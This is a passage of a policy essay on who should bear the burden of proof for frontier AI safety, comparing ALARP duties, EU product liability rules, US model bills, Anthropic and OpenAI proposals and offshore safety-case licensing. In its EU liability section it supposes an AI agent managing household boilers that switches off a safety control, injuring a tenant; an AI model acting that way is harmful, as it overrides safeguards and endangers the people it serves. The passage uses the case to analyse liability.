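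In September, Amodei had suggested two ways of pacing AI. The government could cap the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or it could block models that passed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. By November he preferred the thresholds, which Parekh explains as a way to reward safer models rather than just slower progress. Lifland, a forecaster who studies how to slow AI development, prefers the caps. He expects disputed judgements whenever the government blocks a model, because the science of assessing a model's risks is still poor. He still supports giving the government the power to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. An ALARP duty would require similar disputed judgements about individual safeguards.

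### What a voluntary delay is worth

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes two voluntary precautions that Amodei reported at Anthropic. The company had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay gave it time to protect the model's weights from theft and to work on alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei proposed that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

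An ALARP duty would require a developer to consider measures like these, and people already disagree about what they achieve. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He thought the 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. He estimated that the 60-to-90-day wait would postpone it by about two months.

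Amodei and Lifland disagree partly because they are counting different things. Amodei's six weeks is the delay to Anthropic in return for better security and alignment. Lifland's two or three days is only how much later dangerous models would arrive. A court applying an ALARP duty would have to compare the burden of the delay with everything it achieved, including a lower risk of the weights being stolen, and neither of them gives a figure for that reduction.

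A voluntary precaution could still help a regulator by showing that at least one company found it practicable. Amodei hopes that such examples will spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which recruits and customers favour the more responsible company and its rivals copy it. Examples can spread more dependably under HSE's system, because the regulator can recognise them as good practice for the whole industry.

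### OpenAI's proposal

Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. The essay argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insists that companies should continue to build smarter AI. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes the essay's two principles, that the limits should evolve over time and that a developer should not pass successive capability thresholds without "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

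The second principle comes closer to reversing the burden of proof than anything in Anthropic's draft. A developer that could not show that its safeguards were sufficient would have to stop at the threshold, even if nobody had shown that its next model was dangerous. The principle resembles *Affirmative safety* more than the British duty, because it concerns whether the safeguards are good enough overall, not whether the developer could reasonably have added another. It also depends on the thresholds being in the right place, since a model with weak safeguards and a modest perplexity score might never reach one.

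The proposal has no court or regulator to apply it. Parekh observes that OpenAI names no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. Amodei, by contrast, wants Congress to create an agency able to stop a training run. The OpenAI essay does ask developers to stop in some circumstances, so Downes is harsh in dismissing it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, but he identifies its weakness. If the companies themselves judge whether the evidence is sufficient, and can also agree to raise the limits, a developer risks little by offering poor evidence.

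The companies also disagree about narrower laws. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports a dispute over a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. These evaluations would produce evidence for a regulator but would not by themselves require developers to prove anything.

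### The charge of regulatory capture

In September 2026, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own, without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He argued that product liability should discipline AI companies, and he opposed a system of government approval. In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that companies have shaped rules to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller rivals.

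Some of that criticism would apply to an ALARP duty. HSE does not consider whether a company can afford a safeguard, so a small developer would have to adopt the same safeguard as a large one if their models posed the same risk. However, a small developer with a less dangerous model would have to do less, because the duty depends on how much risk a safeguard removes. A fixed licensing fee or a compulsory audit would not adjust for risk in this way.

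The critics of Anthropic's leaked draft feared the opposite kind of capture, because they thought the company had written rules too weak to restrain it. Someone who shares that worry could still support having a standard, but would have reason to want an independent body to set it.

Sacks's alternative lets companies decide which precautions to take until somebody is hurt. Fear of paying damages may make them careful, but a company cannot pay for a catastrophe if the damages exceed its assets. Amodei thinks liability alone is not enough and wants regulation as well. Europe is also strengthening liability, and Constantin notes that strict EU rules start on 9 December 2026. These rules will make it easier for victims to win compensation, but they do not require a developer to prove beforehand that it has reduced risk as far as it reasonably can.

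### AI under the 1974 Act

HSE says the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 already covers AI in the workplace, because the Act sets goals that apply whatever technology an employer uses. An employer whose use of AI affects health and safety must assess the risk, including the risk of a cyberattack, and put controls in place to reduce it "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a prosecution under the Act's general duties, section 40 would require the employer to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

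This is an ALARP duty with a reverse burden, and it already applies to AI. It falls mainly on employers, such as a warehouse that uses software to direct its forklifts. HSE also regulates AI in the design, manufacture and supply of machinery and other products for use at work, under separate product safety rules. It does not mention the government's 2018 statement that section 6 of the 1974 Act covers AI software.

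A frontier AI developer's legal position is therefore uncertain. It has the same duties as any other employer towards staff in its British offices. If it sells a model to a factory, it might be a supplier under section 6. Section 3 may be wider, because it also protects the public from risks in how a business operates. A prosecutor could try to argue that releasing a dangerous model is part of how a developer operates. HSE does not claim this, and the argument would be harder still to make against an American company that trained and released its model in California.

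HSE also lacks the standards that would make such a duty easy to apply. It says it is helping to develop benchmarks for the safe use of AI and wants to reach a point where AI risk "is no longer novel". Until then, neither an inspector nor an employer accused of doing too little can simply point to recognised good practice. HSE's current projects have little to do with frontier models. They include trials of safety technology in construction and a study, funded by the AI Security Institute, of AI in supply chains for net zero technologies.

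### Binding requirements in Britain

British governments of both main parties have accepted that the existing regulators might not be enough. The Conservative government's 2023 white paper left AI to those regulators, each applying shared principles in its own field. In its February 2024 response to the consultation, the government conceded that general-purpose models fitted this arrangement badly because one model can affect many fields at once. It argued for eventually placing binding requirements on the developers of the most capable systems, but wanted to understand the risks better before legislating.

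In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a new law would make the companies' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding and give the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, more independence from ministers. By the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill or specified how safe a model would have to be, or who would have to prove it. A law matching Kyle's description could require developers to submit to testing without requiring them to act on the results.

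### Would Britain need a separate regulator?

The case for a new regulator starts from a gap in HSE's powers. HSE can ask a hospital whether it uses a chatbot safely, but only the developer can remove dangerous biology from the chatbot's training data. If every regulator deals only with the users in its own field, nobody may be responsible for the precautions that users cannot take. HSE's own principle that those who create risks are best placed to control them supports a duty on the developer and a body with the expertise to enforce it.

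The burden of proof strengthens this argument. Even with a clause like section 40, a prosecutor would first have to prove that the model exposed people to a real risk. HSE's inspectors have little experience testing frontier models. The AI Security Institute has a great deal, but it has depended on companies' cooperation and has had no power to prosecute them.

Carnegie UK preferred to strengthen the existing regulators rather than create a new one. With a new regulator, a company could have to answer to two authorities for the same accident. HSE's hope that employers will one day manage AI like any other risk also fits better with the existing system. Few frontier developers train their largest models in Britain, so a British regulator's strongest sanction might be to keep a model off the British market, which would also deprive British users of its benefits.

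Britain could create a new regulator without creating a new legal duty, as it did for nuclear safety. In 2014, Parliament moved responsibility for nuclear safety from HSE to a separate Office for Nuclear Regulation. That office still enforces parts of the 1974 Act at nuclear sites and expects operators to show that their risks are as low as reasonably practicable.

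## Which burden could be placed on developers, and how much would it change?

Moving the burden of proof onto developers could change the result of many criminal trials but of few ordinary civil cases. In both, it would give developers a reason to produce evidence that outsiders cannot get. The size of the effect depends on what a proposal means by "burden of proof". In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a treatise that calls it one of the "slipperiest" legal terms. In debates about AI it can mean any of these:

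- A legal burden in a criminal trial, as under section 40.
- An evidential burden, which obliges the developer only to raise the issue.
- A presumption in a civil case. Once the injured person has proved one fact, the court assumes another unless the developer rebuts it.
- An applicant's burden before a licensing body, as with new drugs and nuclear reactors.
- A political expectation with nobody to enforce it, such as the OpenAI leaders' call for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards.

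### The £4 million safeguard under five rules

The invented plant's safeguard costs £4 million a year. Suppose the operator left it out, and the only dispute is between experts over how much it would have reduced the risk. After hearing them, the decision-maker thinks it 60% likely that the safeguard was reasonably practicable.

Courts do not put a figure on "beyond reasonable doubt", but 95% sure can serve as an illustration. In this example, a licensing body wants to be 90% sure that the operator has left out no reasonably practicable measure.

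| Rule | Who must prove what | How sure the decision-maker must be | Result at 60% | The operator loses if the probability that the safeguard was practicable is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The prosecution bears the legal burden | The prosecution: the safeguard was practicable | 95% | Acquitted | 95% or more |
| (b) The accused bears only an evidential burden, and has met it | The prosecution: the safeguard was practicable | 95% | Acquitted | 95% or more |
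| (c) The accused bears the legal burden | The operator: the safeguard was not practicable | More than 50% | Convicted | 50% or more |
| (d) A civil regulator bears the burden | The regulator: the safeguard was practicable | More than 50% | The regulator wins | More than 50% |
| (e) An applicant must satisfy a licensing body | The operator: the safeguard was not practicable | 90% | Licence refused | More than 10% |

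Moving the legal burden in a criminal trial from the prosecution to the accused changes the verdict whenever the probability of guilt is at least 50% but below 95%. In a civil case, moving it from the regulator to the operator changes the result only when the probability is exactly 50%. An evidential burden makes no difference once the operator has met it.

The licensing rule is the strictest of the five, mainly because the applicant must show a 90% probability that it has done enough. If it only had to show that this was more likely than not, it would still lose when the chance that it had not done enough was 60%, but it would win when that chance was 40%. Under the 90% standard it loses in both cases. A bill that puts the burden on developers without stating the standard of proof therefore leaves out much of what determines the result.

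The table can't be used to predict how many verdicts would change, because prosecutors choose which cases to bring. They would seldom bring a case that looked only 60% strong if they had to prove that further risk reduction was reasonably practicable, but they could bring it if the accused had to prove that it was not.

A standard of proof also implies a judgement about mistakes. Suppose a wrongful conviction is k times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and p is the probability of guilt. Convicting does less expected harm than acquitting if

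p > k × (1 − p), which is the same as p > k / (k + 1)

A threshold of 95% corresponds to a k of 19. Rule (c) corresponds to a k of 1, which implies that convicting a careful operator is no worse than acquitting a careless one. By the same reasoning, the licensing body's 90% threshold implies that wrongly granting a licence is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing one. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe to be far worse than an unjust penalty might accept those ratios, but the choice needs a separate justification.

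### Ties and gaps in civil cases

Civil courts rarely find the evidence exactly balanced, but an administrative judge did in *Schaffer*. Brian Schaffer's parents thought a Maryland school district's plan for educating their disabled son was inadequate and wanted the district to pay for a private school. The judge put the burden of proof on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal court then decided that the district should bear the burden. The administrative judge reconsidered, found the evidence in "equipoise" and ruled for the parents.

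The U.S. Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents because they were the side seeking relief. It remarked that "very few cases" are so evenly balanced. The Massachusetts Department of Education also says that perfectly balanced evidence is uncommon in such disputes.

Those disputes may be a poor guide to frontier AI. A hearing about a child's schooling can draw on assessments of the child and on teachers who know him, but there may be no experiment showing what a new AI safeguard achieves. If there is no evidence either way, the side with the burden loses, as the National Coal Board did in *Edwards*. Reversing a civil burden would therefore matter most for safeguards that nobody has tried.

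### Who has to produce the evidence

The 60% in the example depends on what evidence the decision-maker has seen. Under rule (a), an operator with an internal study of the safeguard can keep quiet about it and hope that the prosecution never finds it. Under rule (c), silence means conviction, so the operator has a strong reason to present the study if it helps, which might lower the probability to 20%. If the operator produces nothing, the court may suspect that the study was unfavourable. A reversed burden can therefore change the result by improving the evidence, even where the case would not have been close.

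This is the practical side of the argument from access to information, that a party should not have to prove facts that only its opponent knows. The Schaffers relied on this argument, and Justice Ginsburg agreed with them in dissent because the school district was far better placed to show that it had met its duty than the parents were to show that it had not.

The majority called this the parents' "most plausible argument" but rejected it, because Congress had dealt with the imbalance in another way. Parents could inspect the school's records and obtain an independent evaluation of their child. A 2004 amendment also made schools explain their decisions in writing and describe the options they had rejected. Parents who won could recover their lawyers' fees.

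A legislature could give an AI regulator, or injured people, similar rights. The written explanation would be especially useful under an ALARP duty, since it would list the safeguards the developer had considered and its reasons for rejecting them. If outsiders had all this information, the access argument for reversing the burden would be much weaker.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that AI companies' secrecy about testing and safety measures makes it hard to check their claims or establish liability after harm. They propose documentation duties modelled on those in nuclear power, aviation and other industries, and expect good records to reduce the liability of responsible developers.

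A developer's records can also be used against it. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) warn that fear of a negligence claim could discourage developers from investigating risks, because the results might later help a claimant. A reverse burden would weaken the incentive not to investigate, since a developer without records would have trouble defending itself. It would not remove that incentive, because a developer would still lose if its own study showed that a safeguard it had refused was cheap and effective.

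Bearing the burden might also lead an AI developer to spend more on documents for a future trial than on safeguards. The majority in *Schaffer* raised a similar concern about schools. It accepted that putting the burden on them might make them prepare their plans and evidence more thoroughly, but pointed out that the money could go to teaching instead.

### The EU's revised product liability rules

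The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the revised Product Liability Directive, aims to make manufacturers disclose evidence without reversing the burden of proof. It will apply to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether installed or accessed online, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Manufacturers are liable for deaths, injuries and certain damage to property and data caused by a defective product, even if they were not at fault.

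A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, though several rules make this easier.

Suppose an AI agent that manages household boilers switches off a safety control, and an explosion injures a tenant. If the tenant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the developer must disclose the relevant evidence it has, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. That can include putting existing data into a new document the court can understand. If the developer fails to disclose, the court presumes the agent was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury.

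The tenant may still be unable to prove her case because the technology is too complex. If the court agrees that she faces "excessive difficulties", she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works internally. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive's preamble describes this as helping claimants "while avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". The distinction matters more in some European courts than in English or American ones because, as the preamble notes, national law often requires a high degree of probability even in civil cases.

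Suppose a court normally has to be 80% sure of a defect before it finds one. A tenant whose evidence makes a defect 60% likely would lose under the ordinary rule, but with the presumption she would win unless the developer rebutted it. Under a full reversal, the developer would have to make the court 80% sure that there was no defect, so the tenant could win even if a defect was only 25% likely. The rule that reversing the burden in a civil case matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced or missing therefore holds only where the standard is "more likely than not".

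The directive requires manufacturers to prove certain defences. A developer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance. Countries may remove this defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national legislation by the law firm Reed Smith.

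Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because somebody sells a better one, but a rival's better safeguard would be useful evidence under an ALARP duty that further risk reduction was practicable.

The directive might not cover the crimes that worry writers on frontier AI. The preamble links foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A developer whose chatbot helped a poisoner could argue that the poisoner's use was neither lawful nor readily predictable. It could also argue that the chatbot supplied information, which the preamble says is not a product.

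EU countries cannot make these rules stricter or looser except where the directive allows it. A national parliament that wanted to reverse the burden fully would have to do so outside claims for defective products, for instance in its negligence law. National versions may still differ in practice. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals describe the "excessive difficulties" test in less demanding language. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law.

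### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second proposal, the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), covered negligence claims. It came closer to the ALARP question because a negligence claim concerns what the developer should have done. Courts deciding whether the provider of a high-risk system had complied with the AI Act would have considered which safety measures the provider had adopted or refused.

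Under the proposal, a court could order a provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence. If the defendant refused, the court would presume that it had broken the duty that the evidence concerned. An injured person who established the developer's fault, and proved that the AI's output had caused the damage, would not normally have to prove that the fault had produced that output. The court would presume that link if it was reasonably likely, though the claimant might also have to show that the link was excessively difficult to prove. Defendants could rebut both presumptions.

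The European Commission considered reversing the burden of proof but chose presumptions instead, because it feared that a reversal would expose companies to more liability and slow the use of AI. Citizens, consumer organisations and academics who answered its consultation had strongly supported liability without fault and help for claimants with the burden of proof, while businesses had warned against shifting the burden completely. The proposal would still have let member states keep reverse burdens in their own laws.

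The directive would have done little about dangerous advice. Its preamble excluded damage caused by a person who acted on information from an AI system, on the ground that such harm was no harder to trace than harm without AI. This exclusion would probably have ruled out a claim against a developer whose chatbot gave a poisoner instructions.

The European Parliament's history of the proposal, *AI liability directive*, records that a 2024 parliamentary study recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI. In May 2025 the committee on the internal market called the directive premature and unnecessary. The Commission had already announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal, and it formally did so in October 2025. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the official reason was that no agreement was foreseeable.

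The announcement came soon after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says American opposition may have influenced the decision, but adds that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The withdrawal is weak evidence about what governments would accept for frontier developers alone, because the directive covered many kinds of AI.

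### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 campaign for stronger liability in US states includes two model bills that take different approaches to proof. One of them, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would keep the usual rule that the injured person must prove a defect. It would also require courts to consider whether the developer had tested the model properly, protected it against misuse and given people a way to stop it.

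Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years after release. If a developer could not produce the relevant records, the court could infer that they would have counted against it. This resembles the EU's presumption, except that the court could decline to draw the inference.

The bill would reverse the burden of proof on one question. A developer that blamed somebody else's changes to its model would have to prove that those changes were substantial and had caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count, nor would a change that the developer should have known its release would make possible. A developer would therefore have trouble blaming a customer for switching off a filter if it should have expected customers to do so.

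The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make the developer's precautions irrelevant to liability, so nobody would need to decide whether a missing safeguard was practicable. The Act would apply if a frontier model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

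Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, which can be difficult. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses an AI system to help steal someone's bank details, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

Strict liability is harsher than an ALARP duty after an accident, but it can require less beforehand. The plant's £4 million safeguard prevents one expected death a year. If courts awarded £2 million for each death, the safeguard would save a strictly liable operator only £2 million a year in expected damages, so leaving it out and paying the damages would be cheaper. An ALARP duty with a disproportion factor of 3 requires the safeguard.

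Bankruptcy weakens the incentive further. An accident that killed 1,000 people would lead to £2 billion in damages, but an operator with assets of £500 million could lose only those assets. The safeguard cuts the yearly chance of the accident by 1 in 1,000, so it is worth only £500,000 a year to this operator.

### Is it fair to make the developer lose?

Under rule (c), the court convicts the operator even though it sees a 40% chance that the operator did everything the law required. It would also convict if the evidence were evenly balanced, when the chance would be 50%. The basic objection to a reverse burden in criminal law is that it allows such convictions, and this applies however guilty the company looks. The Court of Appeal accepted the burden in *Davies* partly because the defendant knows what precautions it took.

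A developer's better access to information is a good reason to make it produce its test results, cost estimates and reasons for refusing a safeguard. It is a weaker reason to convict a developer that has produced all of these and left the court unsure, because both sides then have the same evidence. A supporter of the reverse burden needs another argument for convicting in that case, such as that a company which creates a risk for profit should bear the uncertainty about how far it could have reduced that risk. That argument is easier to accept for a fine than for a prison sentence.

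A legislature that mainly wanted information could use disclosure duties and presumptions, which would avoid convicting anyone on evenly balanced evidence. But a developer that never tested a safeguard has no results to disclose, and the EU's disclosure rule does not oblige it to run the test. A developer that expected to bear the legal burden would have a reason to run the test before any dispute began, because it might need the result to defend itself.

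## Should the duty be enforced by permission in advance or prosecution afterwards?

British law enforces the ALARP duty in both ways. Most employers can start work without permission, and the regulator can later inspect them, order changes and prosecute. Nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms fall under permissioning regimes, so their operators cannot start until a regulator has granted a licence or accepted a safety case. For frontier AI, advance permission makes most sense for models that could cause irreversible harm. It requires a regulator that can judge the developer's evidence and must give reasons for refusing.

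### Enforcement without permission

A committee under Lord Robens reviewed British safety law and reported in 1972, and Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act two years later. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a paper on the British system by an Australian offshore safety official, notes that the review was planned rather than prompted by a disaster. The approach that followed made those who create risks responsible for controlling them, and favoured laws that set goals over laws that prescribe detailed measures.

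A prescriptive law could still work well. Regulations made in 1965 required a specially appointed person to test every safety device on a power press after anyone had set its tools. Many people credited these rules with a dramatic fall in accidents, though Wilkinson doubts they would have worked as well without active inspectors.

Under the 1974 Act, an inspector who finds a breach can serve an improvement notice, which gives the business a deadline for fixing it. If an activity risks serious injury, the inspector can stop it with a prohibition notice. The regulator can therefore act before an accident and without a prosecution, in which section 40 would put the burden of proof on the accused. But the business can carry on until an inspector finds the danger.

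### Why some industries need permission

The nuclear industry has been licensed the longest. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires a licence before a plant operates, and a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case.

Chemical sites came next. In 1974 a badly executed modification at a plant in Flixborough led to the escape of several tonnes of cyclohexane, and the explosion killed 28 people. An expert committee proposed that operators identify major hazards, control them and plan for emergencies. These ideas influenced a European directive that followed a chemical disaster at Seveso in Italy, and from 1984 British operators had to write safety reports. Under the present rules, known as COMAH, the most hazardous sites must include an ALARP demonstration in their reports, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*.

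Offshore oil and gas adopted safety cases late, after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. The minister told Parliament that the Department of Energy had inspected the platform regularly, found deficiencies and successfully prosecuted the operator, Occidental, over some of them (Hansard, 1990). Lord Cullen, whose public inquiry reported in 1990, thought this system paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety. He recommended that operators prepare a comprehensive safety case for the regulator to keep under review, and regulations requiring this took effect in 1993.

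The Piper Alpha disaster is evidence against relying on inspection and prosecution alone, because the authorities had already inspected and prosecuted the platform's operator. It is weaker evidence against a well-run system of inspection and prosecution, since the Cullen inquiry also found fault with the inspectors.

### From submission to acceptance

The current rules are in *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015). The operator of an oil or gas production platform must send in its safety case at least six months before it starts, unless the regulator agrees to a shorter period. HSE decides jointly with the Secretary of State, whose officials cover the environmental side. HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021) sets out the timetable for a production platform:

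1. **Before submission.** The operator identifies every hazard that could cause a major accident, assesses the risks and chooses its precautions. It has to consider any reservations of an independent verifier about the safety-critical equipment.
2. **Days 1 to 15.** HSE assigns its staff and carries out an initial review. It sends the case back if there is little prospect of accepting it.
3. **Days 16 to 170.** Specialists examine the parts in their own fields and raise formal "assessment issues". The operator has to answer each one, and the specialists can reject an inadequate answer.
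4. **Days 171 to 175.** An assessment manager draws the specialists' findings together and makes a recommendation.
5. **Days 176 to 180.** A senior official, the "decision maker", accepts or refuses the case.

The decision on a mobile drilling rig comes by day 90. An operator can appeal to the Secretary of State against a refusal, but the refusal stands during the appeal.

Once the regulator accepts a safety case, the operator must follow the procedures in it, review it at least every five years and get the regulator's acceptance for any material change. Wilkinson calls this a kind of prescription the operator writes for itself, because departing from the accepted case is an offence. An accused operator has a defence if it proves that following the procedure would have been bad for people's safety and that it had no time to revise the case.

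The regulator can also order revisions, suspend a case or prohibit operation if it considers the precautions insufficient. Permission therefore supplements inspection and prosecution.

### Where the ALARP argument comes in

The first offshore regulations expressly required operators to demonstrate that risks were as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Since 2006, operators have had to show in their safety case that they comply with safety law in general, which includes the ALARP duty in the 1974 Act. HSE said at the time that this did not lower the standard.

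HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, issued in March 2006, describes the argument HSE expects. The operator looks systematically for further precautions, estimates the benefit of each and works out which are reasonably practicable. It should then adopt those and give a timetable for the work.

If the operator uses cost-benefit analysis, HSE expects a disproportion factor of at least 6, because one offshore accident can kill many people and the estimates are uncertain. Very novel designs may call for a higher factor, and most frontier AI models would presumably count as very novel. HSE also wants a detailed explanation when an operator relies on risk calculations to reject a measure that good engineering practice supports.

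The regulator decides whether this argument is good enough. HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, its guidance for inspectors on the earlier regulations, set a fairly undemanding standard of proof. A demonstration was deficient if further risk reduction was reasonably practicable, but "demonstrate" meant "show" rather than "prove", and inspectors were to use professional judgement instead of extensive scrutiny. Accepting a case did not mean the installation was safe.

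An operator might therefore have its case accepted on weaker evidence than it would need at a trial under section 40, where the prosecution could challenge every figure. A law that requires permission can set strict rules on when a developer must make its case but still allow a weak one to succeed.

Requiring permission in advance also shifts the burden of proof to the developer without any change to criminal law. Australia adopted offshore safety cases after studying Cullen's report, even though most of its workplace safety law leaves the burden of proof with the prosecution.

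### How well safety cases have worked

Preparing a safety case has led some operators to find dangers they had missed. Wilkinson describes an operator that found long stretches of pressure relief pipe without emergency shutdown valves on a 1970s platform and spent about £6 million on changes. Another operator moved its workers' accommodation to a separate structure at the end of a 70-metre bridge, far enough away to survive a pipe failure on the main platform.

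Disasters are rare, so it is harder to establish whether safety cases prevent them. Wilkinson cites a 1995 Aberdeen University study, which found that the offshore regulations had improved safety management and awareness of risk. The head of HSE's offshore division wrote in 2006 that incidents had fallen and that he believed the regulations had played a significant part. However, he was judging his own system, and the industry had also acquired a new regulator, which may also have contributed to the fall. *Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

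There is better evidence of how safety cases go wrong. Some older nuclear plants had safety cases that ran to thousands of documents and were of little use to the plants' own staff. On one gas platform, the operator used a risk calculation to argue that a major pipeline beside the living quarters needed no modification. Engineers disagreed, and the operator eventually strengthened the blast walls and pipe supports and fitted a system to release the gas pressure automatically. Wilkinson also found that some poorly run installations had safety cases that made them look better than they were.

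The best-known failure of a safety case involved the RAF Nimrod, a military aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet with the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have exposed the design flaws behind the fire. Those responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. Haddon-Cave also criticised safety cases more widely as bulky documents that companies wrote to satisfy a requirement, and proposed calling them "risk cases" to discourage people from assuming a system was safe.

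The Ministry both operated the Nimrod and accepted its safety case, whereas an offshore operator has to convince a separate regulator. But the Nimrod team had an outside adviser, QinetiQ, which did not prevent the failure. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake of assuming a new model is safe because its earlier ones had served millions of people without a catastrophe.

### Who should work out the precautions?

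A regulator can write specific safety rules for AI developers, or let each developer choose its precautions and justify them in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* gives six conditions that favour the second approach:

- Experts do not know which precise measures would reliably make the activity safe enough.
- Rules, once made, are slow and difficult to change.
- Developers have much better information and expertise than the regulator.
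- The activity poses a high risk, which justifies a higher compliance cost.
- The requirement covers only a few developers.
- Those developers can afford the cost and the legal uncertainty.

According to the paper, most of these are likely to hold for frontier AI. It is less certain that the risk is high, since experts disagree, or that the number of developers will stay small.

These conditions support giving developers the task of identifying adequate precautions, which is not the same as a legal burden of proof. They also don't settle whether a developer must wait for permission. The paper describes one regulator that receives safety cases only for information, and another that uses them after an accident to judge whether the developer was negligent. Either could operate without requiring developers to hold a licence.

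*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure, while closely monitoring how developers comply and quickly building up the regulator's expertise. It suggests that the law should then probably move towards specific rules, such as a set protocol for testing dangerous capabilities. Rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they become outdated quickly and can encourage box-ticking.

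If the government enforced a broad principle like an ALARP duty only by prosecution, the regulator would see a developer's reasoning mainly when something had gone wrong, and would learn slowly which precautions worked. It would learn this sooner from regular safety cases, and could then turn proven precautions into rules for later models of similar capability, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests.

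Schuett and colleagues' advice assumes, among other things, that regulators have limited expertise but are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. These two assumptions are in tension, but they can both be true, since it is often easier to find a flaw in an argument than to design the safeguard. However, a regulator that knows too little could fail at both tasks. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong.

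### The restrictions of June 2026

Something close to advance permission appeared in the United States in June 2026. According to *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, by the advocacy group ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI called the result "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme".

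ARI's conditions for a federal law include a government power to prohibit, restrict or pause a model's deployment in the most serious cases. But it wants a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for doing so, and penalties that do not depend on "political whims".

Offshore operators can read the principles that HSE uses to assess their safety cases. HSE has to explain why it wants a case revised or is suspending it, and the operator can appeal. A developer that receives an informal request from the White House may not know what evidence would change the government's mind, and may have no formal decision to appeal against. The public also cannot tell whether the government is holding back a model because it is the most dangerous or because its developer is the company the government likes least.

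Informal pressure is fast, and a government that discovered an urgent danger could not wait for Congress to pass a licensing law. The need for speed is a good argument for an emergency power, but a poor one for using informal pressure to decide routine releases.

### Irreversible harm and the cost of delay

Prosecution can punish a developer for releasing a dangerous model's weights, but once people around the world have copied them, neither prosecution nor a prohibition notice can recall them. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw access within hours, so a regulator with powers to intervene quickly might not need to require permission in advance. Even then, someone could steal the weights, or the first serious misuse could be catastrophic.

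But every review takes time. Six months is a long delay when developers are competing so closely, and users go without the model's benefits while they wait. Delay is itself a precaution with drawbacks, so the ALARP test can apply to it.

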